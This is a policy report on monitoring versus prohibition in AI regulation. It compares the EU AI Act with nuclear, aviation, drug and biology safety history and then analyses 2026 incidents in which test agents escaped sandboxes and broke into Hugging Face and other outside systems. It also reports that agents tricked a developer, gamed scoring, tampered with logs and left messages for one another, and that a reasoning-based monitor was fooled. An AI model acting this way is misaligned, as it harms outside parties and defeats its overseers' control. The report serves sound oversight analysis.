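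Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent a system from producing the material or sufficiently reduce the chance that it does. A filter that is adequate this year may therefore not meet the standard next year. This keeps the ban up to date without new legislation, but officials have to follow the technology to enforce it. The legislators also stated that the ban, which covers supplying an unsafe product, should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images.

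### General-purpose models and the delayed rules

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, contained four of the eight bans in the Act as first adopted: manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police. The draft also sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, which left no clear place for general-purpose models.

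The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the gap hard to ignore. The member states added provisions on general-purpose AI to their negotiating position that December, and Parliament added duties for the underlying models in June 2023. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. The December 2023 compromise kept binding duties, with extra ones for the most powerful models. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can revise the threshold or designate models below it.

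The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Act's general start date. *Early application of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) explains that legislators wanted to keep pace with the technology. These rules rely on monitoring, so the EU's bans cover only specific uses of AI.

By contrast, the Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The AI Act requires companies to make hiring software, for example, accurate and robust. European standards bodies were supposed to specify how, but they missed their August 2025 deadline, and many countries had not set up the authorities that would check compliance. The European Parliament and Council of the EU therefore concluded that keeping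 the original schedule would raise costs too much.

The delay will affect some systems even after the rules begin, because a high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The delay gives companies sixteen more months to put stand-alone systems on the market under this exemption.

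Simple bans avoid part of this problem. A company doesn't need a technical standard to know that it may not scrape faces indiscriminately, and the first bans took effect six months after the AI Act entered into force. A law that permits an activity under detailed conditions takes much longer to prepare. This speed is an advantage when capabilities change in months, but the advantage is smaller when a ban depends on assessing safeguards, as the newest bans do.

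### No ban on catastrophic capabilities

The EU addresses catastrophic risk through the duties it places on developers of the most powerful models, rather than through the ten bans in Article 5. The bans do not forbid building a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or that could escape its developer's control.

The closest proposal came from one member state, which suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The European Commission considered existing cybersecurity laws sufficient and marked the issue for further monitoring. Its method also makes such bans unlikely, because it set aside incidents that involved only hypothetical risks and had caused no harm. This would exclude many precursors of a catastrophe.

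Defenders of Article 5 can reply that the banned practices violate fundamental rights "by their inherent nature", as the Commission puts it. On this view, nobody needs a trial to find out whether a state should rank its citizens by their social behaviour, because the trial would itself wrong the people in it. Legislators need not wait for more evidence, since it would not change the conclusion. This is a good argument for banning social scoring, and a good reply to the complaint that legislators banned practices before they had seen much harm.

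Only part of the EU's list of banned AI practices is prohibition-first. The bans on manipulation and exploitation apply only where significant harm occurs or is likely, and the rules on police cameras balance privacy against public safety. The Commission also requires substantial evidence before it will propose a new ban. When several groups asked it to prohibit emotion recognition in migration, it declined because it lacked evidence that the high-risk rules would be inadequate, although those rules had not yet taken effect.

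The argument from rights is also of limited help with dangerous capabilities. A model that can design a pathogen may also help design a vaccine, so legislators cannot call its existence wrong in itself and would have to base a ban on an estimate of how likely a disaster is. Article 5 would be an awkward place for such a ban because the AI Act exempts research and testing before release, so none of the bans would yet apply to a model that escaped during testing.

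## What other industries learned from warning signs and bans

AI laws are too new to show whether monitoring catches signs of a catastrophe in time, or whether bans prevent one. Nuclear power, aviation, medicine and biology have decades of experience with both. Regulators in these fields often had a warning before the worst harm occurred, and the outcome depended on who received it and how they responded.

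### How the nuclear industry scores near misses

Nobody may run a nuclear reactor in the United States without a licence, so regulation of the industry is prohibition-first. Once a plant is running, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) monitors it closely. Accidents that damage a reactor's core are too rare for the NRC to learn much by counting them, so its Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates how close lesser events came to causing core damage.

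The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts score events and equipment faults. If an event such as a power failure shut a reactor down, they calculate the chance that such an event would end in core damage, given the state of the plant's equipment at the time. If equipment was broken but nothing happened that required it, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event or fault that scores at least one in a million is normally a precursor. At one in 1,000 it becomes a "significant precursor", which the NRC reports to Congress.

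An example with invented figures shows how this works. A plant discovers that one of its two backup generators has been broken for 30 days. The chance of losing outside power in that time was 1 in 400, the chance that the other generator would also fail was 1 in 50, and the chance that operators would then fail to restore cooling was 1 in 20. Multiplying these gives 2.5 in a million, so the fault is a precursor. Suppose mechanics had also taken the other generator out of service for five of those days. The plant would have had no backup during that time, and the score would rise to about 23 in a million. Neither problem looks alarming alone, which is why NRC analysts search a plant's other reports for faults that overlapped.

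American nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). An initial screening removed 141, and analysts found nine accident precursors among the other 24. A tenth came from an inspection finding about a fault the plant had not reported. In eight of the ten cases, equipment had been unable to function for between 92 days and a year, because a fault in standby equipment can stay hidden until somebody tests it. The detection lag can therefore last months even in a heavily inspected industry. Reactors can usually tolerate this because several other safeguards would also have to fail before the core overheated.

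The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk, so the number of precursors is a poor measure of danger. The NRC concludes that its oversight remains effective. The record is consistent with that conclusion, but it does not show how much of the effect came from the scoring and how much from better training and equipment.

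### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

A review committee recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse precursors. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, a few months after an accident that such analysis might have prevented.

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The instruments showed the water level in one tank rising while the pressure fell, which confused the operators. They concluded that the system had plenty of water and interfered with the emergency supply. Fortunately, the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes.

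Several people recognised the danger. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned colleagues that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake. An engineer at another electricity company sent an analysis of the misleading instruments to both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC, but neither warned the other plants.

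On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They cut the emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours, and about half the core melted. If the operators had left the water running, the core would have survived. Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant.

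Staff noticed the 1977 event, reported it and analysed it, but nobody passed the warning on to the operators of similar reactors. The 18 months available were ample time to write to all of them.

It is less clear that a score would have helped. When the NRC later scored old events with the new method, Davis-Besse's near miss did not stand out.

| Event | What happened | Estimated chance of core damage |
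|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, March 1975 | An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled safety systems | 4 in 10 |
| Davis-Besse, September 1977 | A relief valve stuck open | 1 in 1,000 |
| Rancho Seco, March 1978 | Faulty instruments delayed the operators' response to a loss of cooling water | 3 in 10 |
| Davis-Besse, February 2002 | Cracks and corrosion had weakened the top of the reactor vessel, and other safety equipment was degraded | 6 in 1,000 |

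A regulator working down this list in 1978 would have started with Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco. The score measures how close one plant came to disaster on one day, so regulators could not have used the ranking to tell what the same mistake would do at another plant running at full power. The engineers who worried about Davis-Besse had asked that question.

In the 2002 event at the same plant, a warning did lead to action. In 2001 other plants found cracks in the metal nozzles on top of their reactors, and the NRC told plants at similar risk to inspect theirs. The inspection at Davis-Besse led workers to a place where leaking acid had eaten through the vessel's thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had wanted the inspection done by the end of 2001, but let the plant run for about six more weeks.

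### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Nuclear plants have a legal duty to report. In aviation, the people who know most about a near miss are often those who made the mistake, so they have good reason to keep quiet.

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

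In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report such events and promised not to punish them. Many did not trust the promise, because the FAA could suspend their licences. The following year the FAA handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which had expertise in aviation and no power to punish anyone.

A pilot sends NASA a form with a name and telephone number so that analysts can call with questions before removing the identifying details. The FAA may not use a report against the person who filed it unless it concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days also normally escapes a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to those who can fix them and publishes the anonymous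 reports in a database.

The scheme now receives about 100,000 reports in a typical year. They include details that no instrument would record, such as why a crew misunderstood an instruction. But reporting is voluntary, so the database, like the public collections of AI incidents, is a poor guide to how common a mistake is.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A shortage of information played little part in aviation's worst recent monitoring failure, which involved the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. If the sensor was faulty, MCAS could do this repeatedly in normal flight.

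That happened on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 28 October 2018. The crew cut power to the motor MCAS was using and landed safely, but their written report left out the most alarming symptoms. There was less than a day to respond before the same aircraft took off the next morning and crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

The FAA had longer to prevent the second crash. On 7 November it ordered airlines to tell their pilots how to recover from the fault, but the order did not mention MCAS, FlightGlobal reported. On 3 December FAA staff estimated that unless Boeing changed the software, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people, according to the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

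The FAA's own numbers make this decision easier to understand, although it looks reckless. The 15 crashes were spread over 4,800 aircraft and about 30 years, or up to 144,000 aircraft-years. Around 400 aircraft flying for eight months make up about 270 aircraft-years. If the risk was the same in every year, the expected number of crashes before July was 15 × 270 / 144,000, or about 0.03, so the FAA was accepting roughly a 3 per cent chance of losing another airliner.

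The estimate depended on an assumption that only one crew in 100 would respond wrongly to the fault. By then two Lion Air crews were known to have faced it, and one of them had crashed. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic", although the FAA's head of safety later told the committee's staff that he had not known this. If half of all crews had responded wrongly, the expected number of crashes before July would have been about 1.4. The FAA could argue that its directive had made pilots better prepared than the first two crews, but it had little evidence for a failure rate as low as 1 per cent.

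Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between late October and March, bringing the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. Its crew had cut the power to the motor, as the FAA advised, but could not move the controls by hand at that speed, so they switched the power back on.

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March (FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline*, 2022), after China, the European Union and others had done so. FAA officials had wanted more data first. Individual engineers had already recommended a grounding, and one preliminarily estimated the risk at more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow, according to MarketBeat's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023).

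Steve Dickson, a later FAA administrator, told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash when it made its estimate. The House committee's staff rejected this because Dickson also wrote that the FAA had already decided in November that MCAS needed a design change. Boeing told FlightGlobal that it and the FAA had followed the established process. That may well be true, but it suggests the process was at fault. HSToday reported that in 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions such as groundings, and that the FAA agreed.

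### Thalidomide and the licensing of medicines

Monitors usually need some idea of what to look for, but a regulator that forbids a product until its maker proves it safe can sometimes stop a harm nobody predicted.

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957 as an unusually safe sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It caused missing limbs and other severe defects in more than 10,000 children around the world. The company withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961, after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the defects to the drug. It had been on sale for four years by then, partly because the harm appeared months after the mother took the drug, and partly because most doctors saw only one or two cases.

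In September 1960, the American company Richardson-Merrell applied for permission to sell thalidomide. Under the law at the time, approval was automatic after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the evidence inadequate and asking for more. A letter in a British medical journal had made her suspect nerve damage, and she later asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. She had no reports of birth defects, but her objections held up approval until such reports arrived from Germany.

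The protection was incomplete because Richardson-Merrell had already given millions of tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for loosely supervised trials. At least 17 American children had defects as a result. In October 1962 Congress tightened the rules for trials, required companies to prove that new drugs worked, and ended automatic approval. The EU's rules for real-world tests of high-risk AI still include a similar form of automatic approval.

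The harm from drug licensing is harder to see than the harm from thalidomide. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and he argued that patients had lost more than they gained from it. Other economists replied that the number had fallen in other countries too, so the law could have caused only part of the decline.

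### Side effects that nobody reports

Even careful drug trials miss rare side effects because they usually include no more than a few thousand people. Regulators therefore ask doctors, and in many countries patients, to report suspected reactions once a medicine is on sale.

In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared the number of adverse reactions reported to the authorities with the number found by a more thorough method, such as searching hospital records. In the median study, 94 per cent of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in some settings, but the median share unreported was still 85 per cent in studies that looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug.

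A reporting system that misses 94 per cent of cases can still detect a rare harm. Suppose a million people take a medicine that causes a rare kind of liver failure in one of every 10,000 patients. About 100 people fall ill, and doctors report six of them. Six reports could be enough to start an investigation if the condition almost never occurs otherwise. Reports are much less useful when the harm is common anyway. The painkiller Vioxx, sold from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks, and the decisive evidence came from clinical trials rather than doctors' reports.

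The method also relies on the first 100 cases being tragic but not catastrophic. If a single event could kill a million people, a 6 per cent chance of hearing about each one would be useless, though the same rate might be tolerable for near misses that happen often enough. A monitoring regime's chance of getting a warning in time depends heavily on how often developers notice and report such events.

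### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. Nobody had been hurt, and nobody knew how likely such an accident was.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They had no power to enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

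About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with graded rules. Most experiments could resume with precautions that matched their estimated danger, while a few, such as those with highly dangerous pathogens, remained off limits. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into detailed guidelines, which set four levels of laboratory security and required riskier work to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

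As evidence came in, the institutes began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s they had exempted most experiments. In one test, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The fear proved largely unfounded, but the full pause had lasted only about seven months, a reasonable precaution when nobody could yet measure the danger.

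The pause worked under favourable conditions. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, most relied on public money, and their scientists read the same journals and cared about each other's opinions. No industry yet had billions of dollars at stake. The pause also did nothing about deliberate misuse. The Soviet Union was expanding a secret biological weapons programme at about the same time, and later used the new genetics in it.

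### When each approach worked

Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX are discouraging examples for supporters of monitoring, because more reporting would not have been enough. The NRC and the FAA each had a clear warning months before the larger disaster, and employees who understood it, but neither had a firm rule for responding to it. Officials could always find a reason to wait, such as incomplete data or a fix due in a few months. The FAA also had to weigh a small estimated risk against the certain cost of grounding an airline fleet.

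The aviation scheme suggests that people report readily when doing so protects them and the recipient cannot punish them. The AI reporting laws in California and New York instead fine companies that fail to report, and they provide no neutral body that an engineer can tell about an embarrassing near miss. Fines may work for large, obvious incidents, but they give companies little reason to volunteer small ones.

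Prohibition succeeded where people needed permission before going ahead. Richardson-Merrell needed the FDA's approval to sell thalidomide, so uncertainty about the drug was a reason to keep it off the market. The MAX already had its certificate when the Lion Air plane crashed, so the FAA would have had to justify withdrawing it, and uncertainty favoured leaving the plane in service. Delaying thalidomide and pausing the biology experiments also did little harm, because other sedatives existed and the experiments could wait. A ban on something that thousands of people can do unnoticed, or that companies expect to be very profitable, would be much harder to maintain.

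### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI produces plenty of comparable events for ordinary harms. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, so a tendency to give bad medical advice could show up in reports much as a drug's side effect does. Events on the path to a catastrophe are far fewer, and nobody has a reliable model of that path. The NRC can score a broken generator because it knows roughly how often generators and power lines fail. Nobody has similar figures for how likely an AI agent that has left its test environment is to cause mass harm. Analysts could still follow the NRC's reasoning by asking after each near miss which other safeguards would have had to fail for mass harm to follow. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI policy should use simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence, as well as harms that have already occurred.

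AI also changes much faster than nuclear plants or drugs. Davis-Besse was recognisably the same plant in 2002 as in 1977, so a lesson from one year applied in the next. A licensed drug keeps the same molecule. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in 18 months, the time between the 1977 Davis-Besse incident and the Three Mile Island accident, and a licence or safety score for the old model may not apply to the new one. Some lessons will carry over because developers train successive models in similar ways, but someone has to check that they do.

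Unlike a stuck valve, an AI model might behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. California's lawmakers took this possibility seriously enough to make certain kinds of deception reportable. People who misuse AI can also change their methods once they know what the monitors look for. Older industries have a milder version of this problem because companies react to regulation. In 2013, Boeing employees discussed how presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to stricter certification and more pilot training. The FAA officials responsible for training learned how powerful the software had become only after the Lion Air crash. AI regulators may have to allow for concealment by both the company and the model.

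The most important difference between AI and these industries may be whether society can survive the first accident. The NRC's precursor programme followed a meltdown, the NASA scheme followed a crash, and the 1962 drug law followed thalidomide. These industries became safer largely because they could have a disaster, study it and continue. Of the cases here, only the recombinant DNA pause came before anyone had been harmed. AI may also have smaller accidents first, and governments could learn from them as aviation did. But a regime that works properly only after a disaster offers no protection if the first one kills millions of people or leaves nobody in control of the system that caused it.

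## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 showed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, each disclosed that AI agents had attacked outside computers or tried to deceive outsiders during tests. None of the three reported injuries. The break-ins did limited damage, but they were precursors because they showed that agents could attack real companies without a person directing them.

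Monitoring should have done well here, because the agents were taking tests of hacking skill meant to show how dangerous the models were, and the testers kept detailed records. The testers had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, so this behaviour is probably rarer in ordinary use.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to the news site The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised what had happened. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. In its later technical report, OpenAI says it found evidence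 on 20 July that its own agents might be responsible. It told the public the next day.

That announcement led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models taking hacking tests had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest cases were in April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

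Between 25 and 28 July, agents in a UK AISI test took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, including an attempt to trick a software developer into approving malicious code. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the agents had by then been misbehaving for about three days. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

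| | OpenAI | Anthropic: first three incidents | Anthropic: fourth incident | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Began** | Break-in on 11 July, after warning signs in spring | April at the earliest | January | 25 July |
| **Who noticed** | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | UK AISI's security team |
| **When the tester found out** | 20 July | 24 July | August | 28 July |
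| **Detection lag** | 9 days from the break-in | About three months for the earliest | At least six months | About three days |
| **Who was told** | Hugging Face, owners of other affected services, law enforcement | The outside testing company and the three organisations | Affected parties | GitHub, its affected users and other affected parties |
| **Made public** | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July | September | 4 August |

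Once Anthropic had a reason to look, it needed about a day to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months, so its longest delays had little to do with the difficulty of the search. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that until then, the company watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1 per cent of those runs, the chance of picking at least one of the six would have been 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6 per cent. With a 10 per cent sample, it would have been about 47 per cent. Anthropic does not say how large its samples were. Even if a sample had included one of the six, the reviewer would still have had to recognise the incident from the record.

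### How the first accounts changed

Both companies later corrected or added to what they had said in July. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the technical report, however, the alarm on 19 July concerned agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating the alarm, OpenAI found some Hugging Face passwords and keys and asked the company to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

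Outsiders, not OpenAI, then brought more incidents to public attention. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* relays a Reuters report, based on evidence from six independent investigators, that OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another on ten more websites, including a chemistry teacher's. This was closer to spam than to hacking, and OpenAI says it has found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face break-in.

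Anthropic made a larger correction. Its July search had missed a batch of records, which staff found in August while assembling material for the evaluation organisation METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

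Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the effort to make models behave as intended), because the models had believed that everything they attacked was simulated. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own account of them.

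The change matters for monitoring because some monitors rely on a model's written reasoning. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old records. One kind, which reviews reasoning after the fact, would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. Another kind, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

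METR has agreed to investigate all four Anthropic incidents, with access to staff and to records from outside the period in question. The first term was eight weeks, but METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December, so Anthropic's account of its own incidents remains the main one.

### The warnings OpenAI had in June

OpenAI's detection looks slower than it was, and its response looks better than it was, when both are measured from the break-in. According to the technical report, an agent first left a message for other agents on an unauthorised message board on 12 May. On 26 May, agents reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed at around that time. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI considers the later break-in as much a failure of alignment as of security.

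On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test, and those on call advised that the run need not stop. On 5 July, after a system failed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and tightened access. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

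The agents had begun taking control of that system on 26 June, so the detection lag was one day. By the standard of detection lag against response window, OpenAI's monitoring succeeded, because the break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks after the alarm. But the people who received the warning did not treat it as a precursor. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. As with the 737 MAX, people had the information and time to act, but no firm rule about what to do.

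It is less certain that stopping the run in June would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI might have made a quick repair and restarted, roughly as it did in July. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI has since adopted a firmer rule under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the estimate is for an attack OpenAI had already studied, and the next one may look different.

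Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its explanation of the June decision. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had been involved. Redwood Research notes that they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and that both the earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. The outside reviewers therefore did not examine why competent staff saw the alarm and let the run continue, which is the most useful question for a regulator.

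### Why California's law did not require a report

California's law on frontier models had been in force for more than six months when the Hugging Face break-in occurred. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, says OpenAI did not have to report the break-in because the law covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and this one did neither. KQED also says the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

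The first reason is sound but limited, and the second is doubtful. The act excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked for days on tricking the scoring system into accepting cheats and tried to tamper with logs. A lawyer could argue that this was deception aimed at the developer's controls, which the act covers. OpenAI would still have had to conclude that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

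The other cases fit the deception rule even less well. Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. In the UK AISI test, an agent invented identities and edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but it was trying to fool members of the public. California's rule applies only when a model deceives its developer, so it did not cover some of the plainest deception of the summer.

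Even a broader law would not have made the incidents public sooner in July. A deadline of 15 days from discovery would have given OpenAI until 4 August and Anthropic until 8 August, and both disclosed publicly before then. A legal duty matters more for a company that does not want to disclose. OpenAI did speak to law enforcement and other authorities, a spokesperson told Bloomberg, but it did so voluntarily. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, told KQED that he still considers it strong but does not consider the work finished. Japan's proposed amendment, which includes a duty to report serious harm, might not have covered these events either.

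### Does EU law cover testing?

The EU's rules are broader, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, days after the OpenAI incident became public, as Tech Policy Press points out.

It is debatable whether stealing data from Hugging Face amounts to serious harm to property, which developers must report, but the break-in might well count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's code of practice. A company that had signed the code would then have had five days to report it after learning that its model was involved. The deadline would have been 25 July for OpenAI and 29 July for Anthropic. OpenAI made its public announcement by its deadline and Anthropic a day after its own, though Anthropic may have told the AI Office sooner.

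All this assumes that the AI Act applies to such tests, but the Act exempts research and testing before a model's release. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers think the exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. The text of the Act gives them a strong case, at least for a model that never leaves the laboratory.

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner in charge of technology, told reporters in July that developers must evaluate advanced models, and assess their safeguards, before putting them on the EU market (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). If the law requires this, it covers at least some of what happens before release. But a duty to have assessed a model by its release date does not obviously govern how the developer runs the assessment. It also has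 little effect on a model that nobody intends to sell.

That distinction could decide the OpenAI case. OpenAI attributes most of the break-in to an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, and OpenAI sells a version of that model with safeguards. If the exemption depends on whether a model is on the market, the Commission's best case would be against GPT-5.6 Sol, despite its smaller part. The exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission, although OpenAI and Anthropic both meant to isolate their tests from the real world.

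If the lawyers are right, EU monitoring of frontier models has a large gap before release, which is when these precursors appeared. Companies test their most capable models, often with fewer safeguards, before anyone else can use them. A regulator that can ask questions only after release would have to rely on the company to report what went wrong before then.

### The Commission's inquiries

According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered model security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape.

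Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. Unlike Japan's officials, the AI Office could then legally demand answers, even if the companies later dispute the law's scope.

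On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, so the Commission may be preparing to argue that its powers cover such research.

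As of 6 December, the Commission had made no finding against either company. Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, cautions that a request for information is not an enforcement finding. The first public confirmation of the Commission's requests came about ten weeks after it gained its powers, and about eight weeks later it was reading the replies. That pace is normal for an investigation that may end in a large fine, but it would have been too slow to help in the two weeks between OpenAI's June alarm and the break-in.

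### A success for monitoring, or luck?

The system arguably worked. Tests meant to reveal dangerous abilities revealed them before anyone had used such agents for something much worse. OpenAI's warning reached Anthropic in two days, whereas the engineers who understood the 1977 near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant could not get a warning to other plants in 18 months. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it began its review, and publicly urged other developers to search their records too. UK AISI is auditing its past tests. No reporting law required OpenAI or Anthropic to publish anything.

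The companies also changed how they work. Besides its 30-minute rule, OpenAI shut down the research model involved and later paused some other training. Anthropic built a system that automatically ends a test when a model tries to break out or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and asked outside testers to watch their tests in real time. Supporters of monitoring would say this is how companies are supposed to learn from small accidents.

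But much of the sequence depended on events nobody had planned. Hugging Face was able to spot the intruders, but two of Anthropic's victims were not. OpenAI's decisive alarm was about something other than the break-in. Anthropic searched its records because a rival had been open about its own incident, and found its fourth incident because it was collecting files for somebody else. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, doubts whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. That may be too harsh, because OpenAI found the Hugging Face passwords in its own investigation and would probably have contacted the company anyway, though by then the break-in had been over for a week.

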